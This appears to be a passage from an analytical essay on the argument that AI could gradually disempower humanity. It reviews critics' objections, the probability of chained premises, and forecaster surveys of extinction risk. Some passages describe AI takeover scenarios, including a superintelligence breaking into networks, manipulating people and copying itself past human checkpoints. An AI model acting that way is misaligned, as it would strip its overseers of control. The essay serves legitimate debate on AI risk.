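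Premise 5 is strong if people who lose influence also lose the means to live. Even Barnett would call that a disaster, and the dispute is over how likely it is. There is also a good case that a comfortable population without influence would be in serious danger, because its comfort would depend on systems it could not correct. This argument doesn't rely on a special theory of freedom, but it assumes that people would run their own affairs at least reasonably well.

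A much more contested claim is that losing influence would be a catastrophe even if people were certain to live well forever. This is true only if self-government is enormously valuable for its own sake, or if humans would have made a far better future than the AIs will. It also requires that the value of the AIs' own lives not make up for the loss. Someone who cares only about welfare, and who thinks AIs could flourish as people do, can reasonably reject the claim.

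## How likely critics and forecasters think it is

Many critics don't address premise 5 because they consider the whole argument speculative or overstated. Some say there is no evidence for it, some that it needs too many assumptions to be likely, and some that similar warnings about technology have been wrong before. Others say it distracts people from the harm AI already does, which could be true even if the argument were sound.

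### Evidence for something that has never happened

Some AI researchers state the risk of human extinction as a percentage. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support these figures. She is right in the sense that there are no earlier human extinctions to count, but people can sometimes estimate the risk of an event they have hardly ever seen by studying the steps that lead to it. In 1975 American researchers used the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to calculate that a nuclear reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly that long in total and had five meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, so the estimate was too optimistic but still had some use.

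Some steps in the argument from dependence have more support than others. There is evidence on premise 1 from surveys of firms, on premise 2 from outages and studies of doctors' skills, and on premise 3 from counts of unreviewed code. The final stage, in which institutions no longer need people at all, is supported only by loose comparisons, such as the one with oil states. The objection that there is no evidence is therefore false for the early steps but nearly true for the last ones.

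Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a more detailed criticism in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He supports work on AI safety, but he thinks the classic arguments, chiefly Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, rely on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy examples. One of these arguments is that most possible goals would lead a very capable machine to harm people, so if we build such a machine, it will probably harm people. Garfinkel answers that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet engineers don't build such aeroplanes. He also doubts that a single system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others.

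These objections concern sudden takeover, while the gradual argument doesn't depend on one machine making a leap or on a machine having bad goals. But one of Garfinkel's reasons for optimism does apply to the gradual argument. If AI spreads gradually through the economy and politics, people should see small failures before large ones and have time to prepare. He concedes that this doesn't guarantee they will prepare well, since people have seen climate change coming and still not dealt with it properly. Small failures also help only if somebody notices them, and the staff of the imaginary benefits office could not.

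In 2020, Garfinkel found some newer arguments plausible, but many of them amounted to a couple of blog posts, and he did not want millions of dollars to depend on those. Kulveit and colleagues have since set out the gradual version at much greater length, but their argument still uses concepts, such as "influence" and the "alignment" of a whole society, that nobody has a good way to measure.

### Five premises in a row

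Modest doubts about each premise add up to a serious doubt about the conclusion.

| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

The words "given the earlier ones" are essential. The correct formula is

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

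where the upright bar means "given that". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. With an even chance at each, Trump's chance of clearing all six was about 2 per cent. He cleared them all. One result cannot prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be better than even.

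The premises are related in a similar way. Fierce competition would make AI spread quickly, as premise 1 supposes, and would also make it hard to give up, as premise 4 supposes. Someone might therefore give each premise 50 per cent on its own, but 50, 70, 80, 80 and 90 per cent when assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability of all five would then be about 20 per cent instead of 3. But if rapid spread provokes the resistance that Jedlička expects, premise 4 becomes less likely once the first three have come true.

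The number of premises depends partly on how the argument is presented. Premises 2 and 3 each contain two claims, so the five premises could equally be listed as seven. Someone who gives 80 per cent to every claim that sounds plausible would then arrive at 21 per cent instead of 33, without having learned anything new about AI.

Even if every number in a chain is right, the result is only a minimum for the outcome, because a single chain also leaves out other routes to the same end. Suppose this chain has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human influence, and that in a tenth of the cases where it breaks, people lose their influence anyway, for instance through a sudden takeover. The total is then 20 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 80 per cent, which is 28 per cent.

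Carlsmith used this method for a takeover by power-seeking AI. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this estimate in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", where he argues that well-known estimates of existential risk often have little evidence behind them. He objected that Carlsmith had not done enough to show that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. That objection does not apply to the gradual argument, in which people give the power away, but his general complaint about a lack of evidence does, particularly to the argument's later steps.

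### Points at which people could intervene

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligent machine is very unlikely to exterminate humanity, because people could interrupt the steps that would make it possible. They describe three ways in which one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. None of these fits present AI, which gets all its energy, chips and buildings from people. Before a machine could do without people, companies would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the construction of data centres. Richards and colleagues call each major step a "checkpoint" at which people could change course.

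Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument and two others premise by premise. They think checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would offer little protection, because it could break into computer networks, manipulate people and copy itself to many places. They find the earlier checkpoint, when people decide whether to build it, more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that thousands of people called for in 2023.

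Most of this exchange is about a rogue superintelligence. In the gradual argument, people pass the checkpoints knowingly, because each newly automated mine or factory saves money. The essay is still relevant, because people have a long time to act if full automation of the physical economy is as distant as Richards and colleagues believe. If people had an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping at each of ten checkpoints, they would have only about an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. But if the same competition pushes them past every checkpoint, the chances are not independent, and ten checkpoints are little safer than one.

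According to the "argument from human frailty", AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so society should work on those and need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to understand which weaknesses matter, that some weaknesses may be incurable, and that the argument becomes trivial if every bad decision about technology counts as frailty. The argument is also a very weak objection to the gradual version, because some of the critics behind it expect existing problems with AI to get steadily worse until they amount to a slow disaster. That expectation is close to premises 2 and 3.

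### Earlier warnings

People have often been wrong about the dangers of new technology. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls one false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people might misuse its language model GPT-2, and it invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications. Carlini, who then worked at Google, went to argue that such caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. In his view, the model was harmless only because it was so incompetent, and people had good grounds to worry about its successors.

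Failed warnings of human extinction are not evidence about how likely it is, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. People would survive a permanent loss of influence, however, so they could check past warnings of it. Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. If the chance of that had been 2 per cent in every year since, people would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping it until now. His failed prediction is therefore good evidence that steam engines, cars and ordinary computers posed little danger of this kind. It is weaker evidence about machines that can also take over supervision from people, and the argument from dependence relies on that difference.

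### Whether the worry distracts from present harms

Richards and colleagues think that making AI extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time. They compare the case for this priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They add that the goals can conflict directly. For example, restrictions on releasing AI models openly might make a rogue system less likely, but could also protect monopolies and make AI companies harder to scrutinise. In a 2024 blog post, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, Thorstad adds that companies can use talk of existential risk to look responsible while neglecting the harm they cause now.

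Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that this distraction is happening. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, held steady or grew. This shows that present harms did not lose attention, but they might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.)

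Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence from experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments did not test whether legislators and funders, who have to choose between projects, react in the same way.

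AI researchers also seem able to hold both concerns. In a December 2024 survey, 83 per cent of them considered the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

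The charge of distraction is weakest against the gradual version, because many of the remedies for it also address present harms. Trained caseworkers, a working appeals process and independent audits help a person whose benefits an AI system wrongly stops today, and they also preserve the control that people will lose according to premise 3. Carlini similarly places present harms and "doom" on one spectrum, with more capable models causing worse harms.

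Even a high probability of catastrophe would not settle how much society should spend on preventing it. Thorstad shows this with a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, humanity can expect four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. The gain is one century whatever *r* is, because the danger returns in the next century. People who think the arrival of AI is a uniquely dangerous period reject the assumption of constant risk. If later centuries were much safer, getting through this one would be worth far more.

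### What forecasters have answered

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so the results can be compared across editions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The general question asks how likely it is that further progress in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asks how likely the same outcome is to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*).

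Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the next edition of the survey, not published until September 2026, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group excluded those invited by mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest panel results, from a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). The institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed.

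| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
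| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction, or a major fall in population or wellbeing, caused by AI | Next 1,000 years | 30% |
| Worried group, 2023 | The same | Next 1,000 years | 40% |
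| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human disempowerment, and a different group estimated the chance that inability to control AI would cause it. The second group's median was twice as high, even though inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause disempowerment and so cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A gap of five percentage points between two surveys may therefore mean very little.

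Answers also changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the rise in the general median from 5 to 10 per cent suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2024 about 51 per cent of answers were 10 per cent or higher, just enough to make the median 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

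Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. People who worry about AI might also be more willing to reply, which the researchers tried to limit by revealing little about the content beforehand and paying participants. Portfolio notes that the sample may also be biased because staff of the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which the researchers took addresses. Self-selection was extreme in the audience of a public debate at Harvard University, whose members gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

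### The missing question

None of these figures is a probability of gradual disempowerment. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The 2023 study required extinction or an almost total and lasting collapse of the population or the economy, and the 2026 panel counted deaths. A world in which everyone lives comfortably to 120 but nobody can change anything would not count under these definitions. It might count in the surveys of AI researchers, but only if respondents considered it as severe as extinction, and their answers do not separate the two.

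Two of the 2026 panel's political forecasts are more relevant to the argument. China and Russia are now the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by 2040. Hundreds of millions of people would then lose influence, though at first to other people and not to machines. The median expert also gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so these experts evidently do not think competition makes all restraint impossible.

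The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about the dangers of AI, a sample too small to represent the field. Most saw the main risks in how people use AI and in how its spread affects society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

The thousand-year answers from 2023 may be the most relevant, because premise 1 has no date. The worried group thought a catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did, but over 1,000 years the two groups gave 40 and 30 per cent. The second question also covered milder outcomes, so the longer period alone does not explain why the answers were closer. Still, if the sceptics had assumed the same risk every year, their 30 per cent would have implied nearly 3 per cent by 2100, not 0.12. Many of them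 apparently thought that AI could eventually do terrible damage, but that changes on this scale take centuries.

### What such numbers can show

Changing the wording of a question can alter a forecast more than new evidence does. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every *occupation* to be automatable until 2098. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk it covered. But it counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and single hurricanes have caused that much damage.

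Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would leave little more than three years. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent but gave no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. Christiano, who once expected a slow catastrophe, gave no figure but now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human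 extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Agreement between forecasters is reassuring only if they reached their views separately. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the general survey question. Their typical answer matches the latest median among researchers. But developers train these models on overlapping text, including years of articles about the surveys, so the 241 answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent judgments would be.

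One can check a weather forecaster's percentages by looking at all the days on which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this way, and waiting would hardly help. Suppose a reader finds two forecasters equally credible, one who gives a catastrophe this century a 10 per cent chance and another who gives it 0.1 per cent. If the century passes safely, the reader should raise her confidence in the more optimistic forecaster only from 50 to about 53 per cent, because both thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

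Forecasters' success with other questions is an imperfect guide to their accuracy on this one. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by predicting events less than a year or two ahead. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which is a reason to doubt very low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the record so far favours neither high nor low estimates.

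These numbers therefore reflect the beliefs of informed people, who disagree enormously. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37 per cent, even with the most extreme 5 per cent of answers at each end excluded. The median researcher's estimate of 10 per cent is good evidence that concern about AI is not confined to a few eccentrics, but it does little to establish that the true risk is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 or 30.

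Forecasters could learn more from questions that can be settled within a few years. A panel could predict how long a large tax office would need to restore normal service after losing its AI system, or what share of a company's AI-written code its engineers could explain without AI. By the early 2030s, people would know who was right and could give more weight to the most accurate forecasters' views on premises 2 and 3.
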